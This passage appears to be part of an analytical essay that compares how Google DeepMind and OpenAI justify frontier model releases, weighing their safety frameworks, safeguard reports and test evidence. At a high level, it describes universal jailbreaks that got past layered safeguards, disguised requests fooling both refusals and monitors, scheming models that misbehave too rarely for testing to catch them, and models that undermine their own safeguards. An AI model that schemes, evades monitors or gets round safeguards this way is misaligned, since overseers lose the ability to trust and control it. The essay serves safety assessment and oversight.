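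The score of zero is still good evidence that the model could not run such attacks unaided. DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked, which favours the model. If a model could solve one in five challenges of this kind, it would fail all 13 only about 5% of the time. But DeepMind called these results preliminary and said it hoped to publish more detail later.

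DeepMind also reported counter-evidence. The model found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges it solved, but DeepMind still counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, though it struggled with hard ones.

DeepMind did less to challenge its own conclusion. It described external testers' results on weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage as "consistent with" its internal ones, and said external testing had "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". That may be true, but readers would learn more from the strongest objection any tester raised and DeepMind's reply.

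The outside testers chose their own methods, which gave them some independence. But they tested a slightly earlier version of the model, and there is no sign that anyone asked them to review DeepMind's argument. DeepMind's own cybersecurity experts decided what the scores meant. Before running an experiment on whether Gemini could manipulate people, DeepMind did get approval from an ethics committee that it runs but that outside academics chair and staff. That committee protects participants in experiments, and the report mentions no similar group to review the release.

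Only one sentence in the report is relevant to the power to stop a release. DeepMind wrote that because the model had reached no CCL, "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment". It did not say who "we" were or whether anyone had disagreed.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which analyses documents from three companies, including this report, proposes that outsiders should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk. Otherwise they get "a summary of institutional judgement". DeepMind publishes enough about cyberattacks for a reader to follow these steps most of the way to the safety claim, but not to the mitigations or the remaining risk.

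### Arguments in one chapter, results in another

Google DeepMind's clearest argument was about AI research. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on five research tasks that take human engineers several hours each, giving it 16 two-hour attempts at each task. The model scored about twice as high as its predecessors on two of them, but its overall score was "substantially below" the alert threshold. DeepMind reasoned that these tasks cover only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up the whole job. This makes sense, but the argument will stop working once models do well on the five tasks, because high scores on such a narrow set won't show whether the models can do the rest of the job.

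The chapter on manipulation is closer to a checklist. DeepMind recruited 610 people, had some of them discuss an issue with a chatbot and gave the others flashcards with common arguments. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds". But it did not publish the thresholds or explain how a shift in someone's opinion, or willingness to sign a petition, relates to severe harm. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't help outsiders much, because they don't know how close that model was to the thresholds.

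DeepMind gave many reasons for its conclusion about weapons but weakened the standard of proof. It said its experts use the evidence to decide whether they "can rule out" severe additional harm. It concluded only that the results "do not show evidence" that the model would help a poorly or moderately resourced attacker enough to cause such harm. The second statement is easier to support, since weak tests also fail to show evidence of danger. DeepMind had better evidence than that wording suggests, including red-teaming by specialists who compared the model's answers with what an attacker could find on the web. It also considered early results from Panoplia Laboratories' randomised trial of whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work. DeepMind called those results a useful signal but didn't say what they were.

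### Why the threshold carries the decision

Google DeepMind requires a safety case only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so staff who judge that a model has reached the alert threshold but not the CCL are also deciding that nobody has to write one. The company then only has to show that the model is not capable enough to reach the CCL, rather than that its safeguards are good enough, and it can describe the safeguards as a precaution. DeepMind's argument for releasing Gemini 3 Pro did not depend on its cyber safeguards, so the company never had to show publicly how often they failed.

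The gap is widest for cyberattacks. DeepMind's TCLs cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not cyberattacks, so the framework doesn't require a residual risk assessment for cyberattacks until a model reaches the CCL. All four models in the table had reached the cyber alert threshold.

A finding that a model is below a CCL can be a good inability argument, and requiring a second document might add little. But this finding gets less formal scrutiny than the safety case it replaces. DeepMind could fix this by having the governance body that reviews safety cases also review the threshold decision whenever a model sets off an alert.

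### Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long, while the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card had six. It fills some of the gaps in the Gemini 3 Pro report. A separate chapter on safeguards against misuse includes evaluations of how much harmful activity they cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, both for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. The chapter on weapons has a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. A safety case for misuse would need this material, but the chapters on misuse and safeguards have no section presented as a safety case.

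Besides running benchmark tasks, Google looked for signs that AI was speeding up research in its own laboratory. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. This evidence is more direct than benchmark results because the relevant CCL depends on whether a model has accelerated AI development.

Argon was also the only model in this series that Google clearly released in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that vetted security specialists got it first, through the Fairwind Program, without the usual cyber guardrails. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported Google saying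 that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

There is a sensible argument for giving specialists access first, since defenders can repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. But the two releases need different justifications. Google can cite tests of its guardrails to support the public release. Those tests are irrelevant to the specialists' version, so Google has to show how carefully it chose the users and what would happen if one of their accounts were stolen. There is no public sign that a safety case led Google to stage the release.

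Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a newer model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Earlier Gemini models had repeatedly set off alerts in the cyberattack domain, and Gemini 3 Pro had failed at long tasks in the 13 harder challenges. The framework requires a new assessment for a later version of a model only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier justification for accepting the model's risk. *Model cards*, a dated list on Google DeepMind's website, has no card for Carbon between Argon's entry of 13 October 2026 and the next entry, dated 5 November.

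## What does OpenAI's Safeguards Report contain instead of a safety case?

Google DeepMind required a document called a safety case but said little about how reviewers should judge one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no document by that name, but it explains in more detail what staff should write before a risky release. The main document is the Safeguards Report, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025 to replace a simpler method that scored each model before and after mitigations.

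### The beta: two scores and a cut-off

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, five months before DeepMind's first framework. It covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff would rate a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations, and record the ratings on a Scorecard. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating after mitigations was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

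A short description defined each risk level. For weapons, a model posed medium risk if it helped existing experts create a known threat, and high risk if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create one. OpenAI's rule was not to release a model that still posed high risk after mitigations, so readers could identify a finding that would block a release. DeepMind never published a rule this clear for misuse.

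An early forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, praised the idea of tying deployment to test results "in a prespecified way". It then retracted most of the praise and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds. OpenAI called the levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

To show how the Scorecard might look, OpenAI filled one in with made-up ratings and letters in place of percentages. In this example, a model can complete some freelance jobs online before mitigations and none afterwards, which helps lower its autonomy rating from medium to low. The weak point was that staff would get the second rating by running "the same evaluations" on the model with its safeguards in place.

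### Why OpenAI called this a "flawed approach"

In the change log for version 2, OpenAI said it was moving beyond "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". It did not explain the flaw, but Zach Stein-Perlman did in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that safeguards usually work when someone asks a harmful question directly, but that users can get around them by jailbreaking the model.

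Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about weapons. OpenAI trains it to refuse such questions, and it now answers 3. On the Scorecard, the risk has almost disappeared. Then somebody posts a prompt online that gets the model to answer 78. The model still had the knowledge, and the second test measured only how it responds when people ask directly, but someone prepared to spend months on a weapon will keep trying after a refusal.

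The second score can also make a release look too dangerous, because some safeguards apply to users and don't change the model's answers. In the beta, OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties might be an effective mitigation, but that restriction wouldn't change the model's score on a weapons test. OpenAI did say that staff would try to test the "worst known case" after mitigations too, so a careful team could have added jailbreaks. That team would then have been testing the safeguards rather than repeating the capability tests.

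Version 2 separates capability tests from safeguard tests. Staff find out what a model can do by testing a variant that almost never refuses, and they find out whether the safeguards hold by attacking them. Stein-Perlman, who was otherwise critical, thought OpenAI was now "thinking more clearly about how evals and mitigations fit together".

But OpenAI also dropped the cut-off for how much danger could remain after mitigations, though it could have kept it and found a better way to measure that danger. It removed the low and medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two months earlier, DeepMind had similarly dropped the number of incidents that staff were supposed to set in advance.

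Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the change "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but thought it made no functional difference, since under both versions OpenAI planned to use safeguards to remove a high risk. He is right about the plan, but the change still matters to anyone inside OpenAI who doubts that the safeguards are good enough. Under the beta, that person could ask for evidence that the model had been reduced to medium risk as the framework described it, whereas under version 2 they have to win an argument about what "sufficiently" means.

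Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that removing the "medium" level encourages OpenAI to deploy models with medium capabilities for severe harm without additional safeguards. This is less convincing, because the beta already allowed OpenAI to deploy such models, and the company had done so with o1.

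### The Capabilities Report

Under version 2, OpenAI starts with threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The thresholds mark the points at which a capability would meaningfully increase the risk of such harm. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

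Before deployment, OpenAI staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff use the model's strongest settings and the best available software tools to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this report as the renamed Scorecard.

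The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group also makes a "holistic judgment" about the rest of the evidence, so the scores alone don't determine its decision. If it concludes that the model is below High, it may recommend no further action, and OpenAI doesn't have to write a new Safeguards Report. OpenAI can then release the model on a short inability argument, as DeepMind does with models below its CCLs.

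An inability argument has to put an upper limit on what the model can do. OpenAI says it regards any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Stein-Perlman replied that finding an upper limit is the whole point of the tests, and that OpenAI could get one by adding a safety buffer, an allowance for what better testing might reveal. Version 2 doesn't mention a buffer.

OpenAI later filled part of this gap with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

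### What goes into the Safeguards Report

When a model seems likely to cross a threshold, staff begin work on safeguards without waiting for the SAG's decision. OpenAI sets out three steps:

1. Identify the plausible ways in which severe harm could happen in the proposed deployment.
2. For each of these, identify safeguards that exist or that OpenAI should build.
3. For each safeguard, choose a way to measure its efficacy and an "efficacy threshold".

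Staff first ask how the system could hurt people and then which safeguards would help, an order a safety engineer would recognise. Many checklists instead start from the safeguards a company already has.

Staff then compile the Safeguards Report, which should include:

- the ways severe harm could occur, each matched to safeguards and security controls;
- details of how well the safeguards work;
- an assessment of the residual risk of severe harm;
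- any notable limitations of the information.

OpenAI requires staff to choose efficacy thresholds, but it doesn't require the Safeguards Report to include them or list the safeguards that fell short. It would be sensible to include both anyway, because a 2% failure rate means little to a reviewer who doesn't know whether the target was 1% or 5%.

The word "should" is also weaker than "must". Coggins and colleagues grade the framework's provisions on a scale from "allow" to "demand" and find that OpenAI requests some evaluations but demands none. They reason partly that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of any voluntary policy, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's wording is weaker than anyone else's.

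Each report covers a particular deployment, as a safety case would. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model or publishes its weights, the old report may no longer apply and staff have to reassess the safeguards. But OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing. That saves effort, but a monitor that worked on one model's output may miss problems in the output of a stronger one. Mowshowitz suggested writing the assumptions into the conclusion, for example, that a model is acceptable with certain safeguards and without fine-tuning. If OpenAI later allowed fine-tuning, it would be clear that the conclusion no longer applied.

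### The SAG's three findings

The SAG compares the safeguards with the model's capabilities and the threat models. It also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. It can then make one of three findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommends deployment.
2. It wants further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends different deployment conditions or better safeguards.

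OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The SAG tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks", which is reasonable when a small change will fix the problem. But the SAG has no option meant for a model that no available safeguard would make safe enough. It could presumably keep choosing the third option, but it would then have to recommend a fix, and it might not know of one.

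### A borrowed format and one "Safeguards case"

OpenAI says in a footnote that its two reports parallel those in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival developer. It may have chosen the names to match that format, so its avoidance of the term "safety case" in 2025 is poor evidence that it rejected the idea.

The phrase "Safeguards case" appears once in version 2, in a table of capabilities that OpenAI wants to study but does not yet formally track. One of these is a model's ability and tendency to undermine its own safeguards. If a model with High or Critical capabilities shows this, OpenAI may "require the Safeguards case to be robust" to it. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, but another row mentions a "'misalignment' safeguards report", so the two terms probably refer to the same document.

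The slip is weak evidence that someone at OpenAI thought of the report as an argument. The instruction it contains is still a good one, because it identifies a specific reason the safeguards might fail (a "defeater", in a safety case) and calls for a response to it.

OpenAI's later language suggests that it distinguished safety cases from ordinary safety documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says that documentation for training runs should ideally "rise to the level" of safety cases. It defines these as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk".

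### The claims about malicious users

Version 2 comes closest to a safety case in an appendix that links claims to safeguards and to tests of those safeguards. OpenAI considers two main sources of severe harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model. For malicious users, it lists three possible claims:

| Claim | Examples of safeguards | Examples of efficacy tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Robustness:** users cannot get the harmful capability out of the model | Refusal training, removing dangerous knowledge, resistance to jailbreaks | Red-teaming, jailbreak bounties, the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments |
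| **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI stops or catches users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Automated monitors, human review, account bans | How much misuse the monitors catch, how fast staff respond, how long a known jailbreak takes to fix |
| **Trust-based access:** the people who get access will not use it to cause severe harm | Identity checks, limits on who gets stronger capabilities | Gradual release to more users, with monitoring for abuse |

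This is much better than a list of safeguards, because each safeguard has a stated purpose and a way to test whether it achieves it. If a red team gets past the refusals in an hour, a reviewer can see that the robustness claim is in doubt and that OpenAI must rely more on the other two claims. The table has the claims and evidence that Goemans and colleagues' template calls for, but few of the arguments that would connect them.

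The proposed tests vary in quality. The only test for trust-based access is to admit more users and watch for abuse, so OpenAI may learn that its trust was misplaced only after somebody has misused the model. That might be acceptable for safeguards against small-scale fraud, but it is a poor way to test those against biological weapons.

Stein-Perlman similarly doubted the value of counting jailbreaks in earlier deployments, which he thought gave little evidence about a sophisticated team repeatedly jailbreaking a new model. He guessed that OpenAI might be thinking of harms where it would worry about a hundred teams succeeding but could accept a few. If so, OpenAI must decide how many successes it would accept before it can choose the right test.

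OpenAI says safeguards can be sufficient if "one or more" of the claims sufficiently addresses each of the "plausible known vectors", meaning routes to severe harm. It says elsewhere that it believes in defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection, but under this test it may rely on a single claim for a given route.

Mowshowitz objected more to the word "known". He argued that OpenAI was assuming it could list the dangers and deal with them one at a time. He thought this could work for models whose actions people can anticipate, but not for models that know more than the people making the list. The beta had a separate category for "unknown unknowns", and he regretted its removal. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because he thought the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

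A safety case can also miss dangers, but a good one has to explain why the search for them was thorough enough. OpenAI asks for the list of dangers but not for that explanation.

### The claims about a misaligned model

For a model that might cause severe harm on its own, OpenAI lists five claims. They fit three of the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues described in 2024:

| Claim | Kind of argument | Example of an efficacy test |
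|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own | Inability | Tests of long tasks without human direction |
| The model applies human values even in new situations | Trustworthiness | Red-teamers try to provoke deception or scheming |
| The model follows instructions, and these rule out severe harm | Trustworthiness | Large-scale use or tests in realistic settings |
| People and AI monitors catch harmful actions in time | Control | Red-teamers train a hostile agent or pretend to be one |
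| The model lacks the access it would need | Control | Red-teamers attack the restrictions on the model |

DeepMind described inability and monitoring arguments about misalignment in February 2025, then deleted them in September. After that, OpenAI's framework, which did not use the term "safety case", contained more detail than DeepMind's on how to argue that a misaligned model was safe.

Stein-Perlman was most worried about the two trustworthiness claims, because OpenAI proposed to support them by watching how models behave. A scheming model could misbehave so rarely that testers would probably never see it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it does so in one of every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of finding nothing, while ten million tasks in deployment would include about 100 harmful actions. A clean record in testing is therefore much weaker evidence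 for a model used on a huge scale.

Mowshowitz largely accepted the principle that OpenAI may deploy a model if it can show that the model can't cause severe harm, but he doubted that the defences would hold. He also thought that if a highly capable model was actively undermining its safeguards, OpenAI should not respond by adding more safeguards and releasing it. He accepted control as an extra layer of defence, but wrote that "AI Control as a Plan A is madness".

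OpenAI clearly requires safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal use of a model at the High threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The guidelines for that threshold list only security controls, so OpenAI would have to protect such a model from theft but wouldn't have to argue that the model won't sabotage the research it is helping with. DeepMind required a safety case for large-scale internal use of models at its own AI research thresholds from September 2025.

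OpenAI may have intended to cover more. It lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" if a model can carry out long, harmful plans without human direction and has High capabilities in any tracked area. Stein-Perlman found the wording confusing and could not tell whether OpenAI would measure the ability to carry out such plans.

### One success or six?

The claims tables encourage staff to test each safeguard separately, but the SAG has to judge what happens when an attacker faces all of them at once. In an invented example, people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model. Refusals stop all but 2%, the monitor misses 10% of those, and half of the attempts it misses succeed, so one attempt succeeds overall.

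This calculation assumes that a request that gets past the refusals is no harder than usual for the monitor to catch. But an attacker might disguise a request as a chemistry student's homework, which could fool both the model and the monitor. If so, the monitor might miss 60% of these requests:

| | Monitor works as well as usual | The same trick weakens the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
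| Attempts that get past refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts that the monitor misses | 2 | 12 |
| Successful attempts | 1 | 6 |

A test in which the monitor catches 90% of ordinary harmful requests is consistent with both columns. To find out which column is more accurate, a red team has to attack the whole system or test the monitor on requests that have already got past the refusals. OpenAI's framework allows such a test but doesn't require one, though a good assessment of residual risk would need it.

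Even with the right column, the SAG would need to know the average number of successes OpenAI will tolerate before it could make a recommendation. If the limit is 0.1, both results rule out the release, and if it is 10, both allow it. If it is 3, the recommendation depends on whether the same trick beats both safeguards, and the SAG should ask for more evidence on that. A limit would therefore help reviewers decide which doubts to investigate, as well as when to recommend against release.

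In Version 2, OpenAI defines a severe outcome as one that causes thousands of deaths or serious injuries, but gives no number for how likely such an outcome may be before a release becomes unacceptable.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism, and OpenAI's best answer

Stein-Perlman wrote that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for both the misuse and the misalignment safeguards. He noted that "sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". In other words, the phrase describes the right amount of protection for every model, so it doesn't help anyone decide how much a particular model needs. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

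The best defense of OpenAI's framework is its efficacy threshold. Staff set one when they select each safeguard, so they have to decide early what counts as good enough. DeepMind has asked for nothing this specific since it dropped its robustness target in February 2025. OpenAI can also fairly argue that the right threshold depends on the deployment, since a model for a few vetted laboratories doesn't need the same protection as one for the public. It has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, so outsiders might be able to judge the standard from how OpenAI applies it.

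This answers part of the criticism by showing that OpenAI intended to have standards, but it doesn't show what they are or how staff should choose them. Setting a threshold for each safeguard also doesn't set a limit on the risk that remains. In the example above, suppose OpenAI had required refusals to stop 95% of attempts and the monitor to catch 85% of harmful requests. The safeguards would pass separate tests with 98% and 90%, but six attempts could still succeed when OpenAI expected one. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the monitor to catch 85% of the requests that get past the refusals. The monitor in the bad case would fail because it catches only 40% of those.

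OpenAI could set an overall standard without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. For instance, it could have adapted the beta's descriptions and said that, with safeguards in place, a determined novice must get no more help from a High model than from a model below the High threshold. Red-teamers could test that claim, and readers would know what result would refute it.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 comes closer to a safety case in one respect, because OpenAI says it documents its justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". The framework also sets a much lower threshold for the harms it considers, which include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI will not deploy a model without further mitigations if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk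 levels", but it gives no figure or description for those levels.

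## What evidence backed OpenAI's releases at the High threshold?

OpenAI first used version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and argued that they were too weak to cause severe harm. Three months later, it treated a release as High for the first time. It could no longer make that argument, and from then on it had to show that its safeguards would work.

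### o3: too weak to need a Safeguards Report

In its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), OpenAI reported that the SAG had found both models below High in all three tracked areas. Staff therefore did not have to write a Safeguards Report.

The evidence was clearest for cyberattacks. o3 solved 59% of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises but could not complete either of two simulated network attacks, even with hints. It succeeded only when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges.

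The biology decision was closer. o3 scored above the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs on one test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI argued that the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, but that these experts already knew most of what they needed. It described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would have met the High threshold. OpenAI didn't say what score would have put o3 at High, so readers had to take the most important comparison, between o3's results and the threshold, on trust.

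OpenAI added a biology monitor to o3 anyway. In a simulation using 309 unsafe conversations from red-teamers, the monitor missed only four. OpenAI cautioned that the simulation left out attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them. This gap mattered little for o3, because the case for releasing it did not depend on the monitor.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and read a user's connected files. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already come close to the threshold and each new one was slightly more capable, so a company that judged each step separately could cross the threshold without noticing.

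The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. But when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature, it answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that rarely refused requests. They thought it could save people with laboratory experience days of research, although its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

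The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification before it had proof. The praise was deserved, because OpenAI could have used these results to make another inability argument but instead took on the harder job of defending its safeguards.

### From the threat to the safeguards

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to map the steps an attacker must complete, and focused on two routes to severe harm. In one, a novice uses the model to make or obtain a known biological threat, the danger that defines the High threshold. In the other, an expert gets direct help with a known threat. OpenAI added the expert route because its advisers were worried about it, though the definition of High didn't require it.

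Staff then looked for steps where failure would stall an attacker and where an AI model would be especially useful. They concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Much of the later argument depends on this conclusion, because such prolonged questioning gives OpenAI time to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis was sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives and resources, and said it would revisit those assumptions if, for example, other companies released unexpectedly capable models.

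The safeguards came in layers:

- **Training.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.
- **Monitoring.** A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology. A slower reasoning model then judged whether each response was safe to show. Both ran on all of the agent's traffic.
- **Enforcement.** Automated systems and human reviewers looked for users who were trying to create a biological threat, and banned them. In extreme cases OpenAI might tell the police.
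- **Repair.** A team watched for new jailbreaks and patched them, with a bounty for researchers who found one that worked across many harmful requests (a "universal" jailbreak).
- **Security.** OpenAI guarded against theft of the version that rarely refused.

OpenAI published results for the main automated layers:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hard prompts written by red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% of answers safe |
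| Training | High-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of answers safe |
| Topic classifier | Conversations resembling ordinary traffic | Caught 96% of those about biology |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed | Caught 83.8% |

OpenAI did not combine these figures, but a rough calculation shows how the layers work together. Of 1,000 hard prompts, the model would answer about 121 unsafely. If the two monitoring stages caught 80% of those, about 24 harmful answers would reach the user. An attacker who needed 30 such answers would have to send well over 1,000 prompts, giving OpenAI many chances to spot the account. A universal jailbreak would remove most of that protection, which explains why OpenAI put most of its effort into preventing such jailbreaks.

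The true figure could be much higher than 24 if prompts that fool the model also tend to fool the monitor. It could also be lower, since OpenAI chose test cases that an older monitor had got wrong. OpenAI required the topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology conversations but published no minimum for the training or the reasoning monitor. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 83.8% was a comfortable pass, a narrow one or the best staff could achieve.

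### What the testers found

Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI said it had dealt with those 16 submissions before release, either by fixing the problem or by deciding on review that its policy allowed the content.

The UK AI Security Institute found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, its staff identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The testers had advantages ordinary attackers would lack, including access to the monitor's written reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. OpenAI patched all seven vulnerabilities. When it published the card, it still planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing.

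FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways to get past some, but not all, of its layers of defence. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models. But it warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so a failure in that monitoring could cause the other defences to fail.

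OpenAI tested enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal review process. The system flagged every active red-teamer, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report how long it took. Speed matters as much as detection here because OpenAI claimed it would respond before misuse led to severe harm.

The company also ran an experiment in which people with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing known biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. For one biological agent, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it.

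OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect large enough to put the average participant using ChatGPT agent ahead of about 73% of those without it. The results are decent evidence against an effect that large, but they don't rule out a moderate one. The length of the quizzes is a bigger problem, because the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model works for weeks or months, and an hour is too short to show what a patient novice could piece together in that time.

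### The case for release, judged by the five tests

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk "sufficiently minimized", mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for harmful biological content might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

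The third reason is the weakest, because someone planning an attack has a strong incentive to keep a jailbreak secret. OpenAI also searched its own traffic for jailbreaks, but a good one might evade detection.

Even so, the card is much more than an evaluation checklist. OpenAI claimed that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways" in its threat model, which is a claim a tester could refute. But the claim is too strong for the evidence, and OpenAI retreated from it a few pages later when it accepted that unknown jailbreaks might exist. Its actual argument was that the remaining risk was low enough, but it neither quantified nor described "enough". The card therefore only partly passes the first test, which requires a claim and a level of acceptable risk.

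The early steps of the reasoning are good. Readers can follow how an attacker's need for persistence led OpenAI to worry about universal jailbreaks and to build account enforcement. The argument is weaker near the end, where OpenAI uses a set of test scores to justify the word "sufficiently" without explaining what scores would have been too low. OpenAI also cites the one-hour quizzes as evidence that users could not gradually extract dangerous information over several sessions, but the quizzes did not test this.

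OpenAI was unusually open about evidence against its position. It published the seven attacks, FAR.AI's warning and SecureBio's finding that the agent had some qualitatively new capabilities that would be useful to a malicious person. It patched the seven attacks. However, when OpenAI explained why the remaining risk was acceptable, it did not address its testers' most useful objection, the possible single point of failure.

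Outsiders helped with the threat model and tried to break the safeguards, but there is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI reviewed the whole argument. The SAG reviewed it, using the internal Safeguards Report. Testing clearly changed the product, since OpenAI fixed problems before launch that it would otherwise have shipped. But OpenAI did not state any test result that would have delayed the launch if staff had been unable to fix the problem in time.

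### GPT-5 and the open-weight models

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later and treated its reasoning version as High in biology too. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did this mainly "to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". It used the same monitors as for ChatGPT agent and reprinted the old results without separately retesting the monitors. Reusing the results was reasonable for the topic classifier, which only has to recognise biology, but riskier for the monitor that checks answers, since a new model may phrase dangerous content differently.

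The new red-teaming partly made up for this. Nineteen biologists using the API, which lets developers build a model into their own products, reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that only three contained information practically useful for weapons, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. In a separate competition run by the security company Gray Swan, fewer than 1% of 28,367 attempts produced a high-quality jailbreak. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found none that was both harmful and could get past the monitor.

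The enforcement argument is weaker for the API than for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI bans users who seek dangerous content, but in the API it may see only the developer's account, with thousands of unknown people behind it. OpenAI introduced an optional label that developers could attach to each user, and said it might cut off developers who refused to use the label after repeated harmful requests. It may therefore not be able to identify the person to ban until after the first warnings.

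The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched" and that anyone developing it in practice would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban. FAR.AI found a possible route past the monitoring, though the model's answers became much worse.

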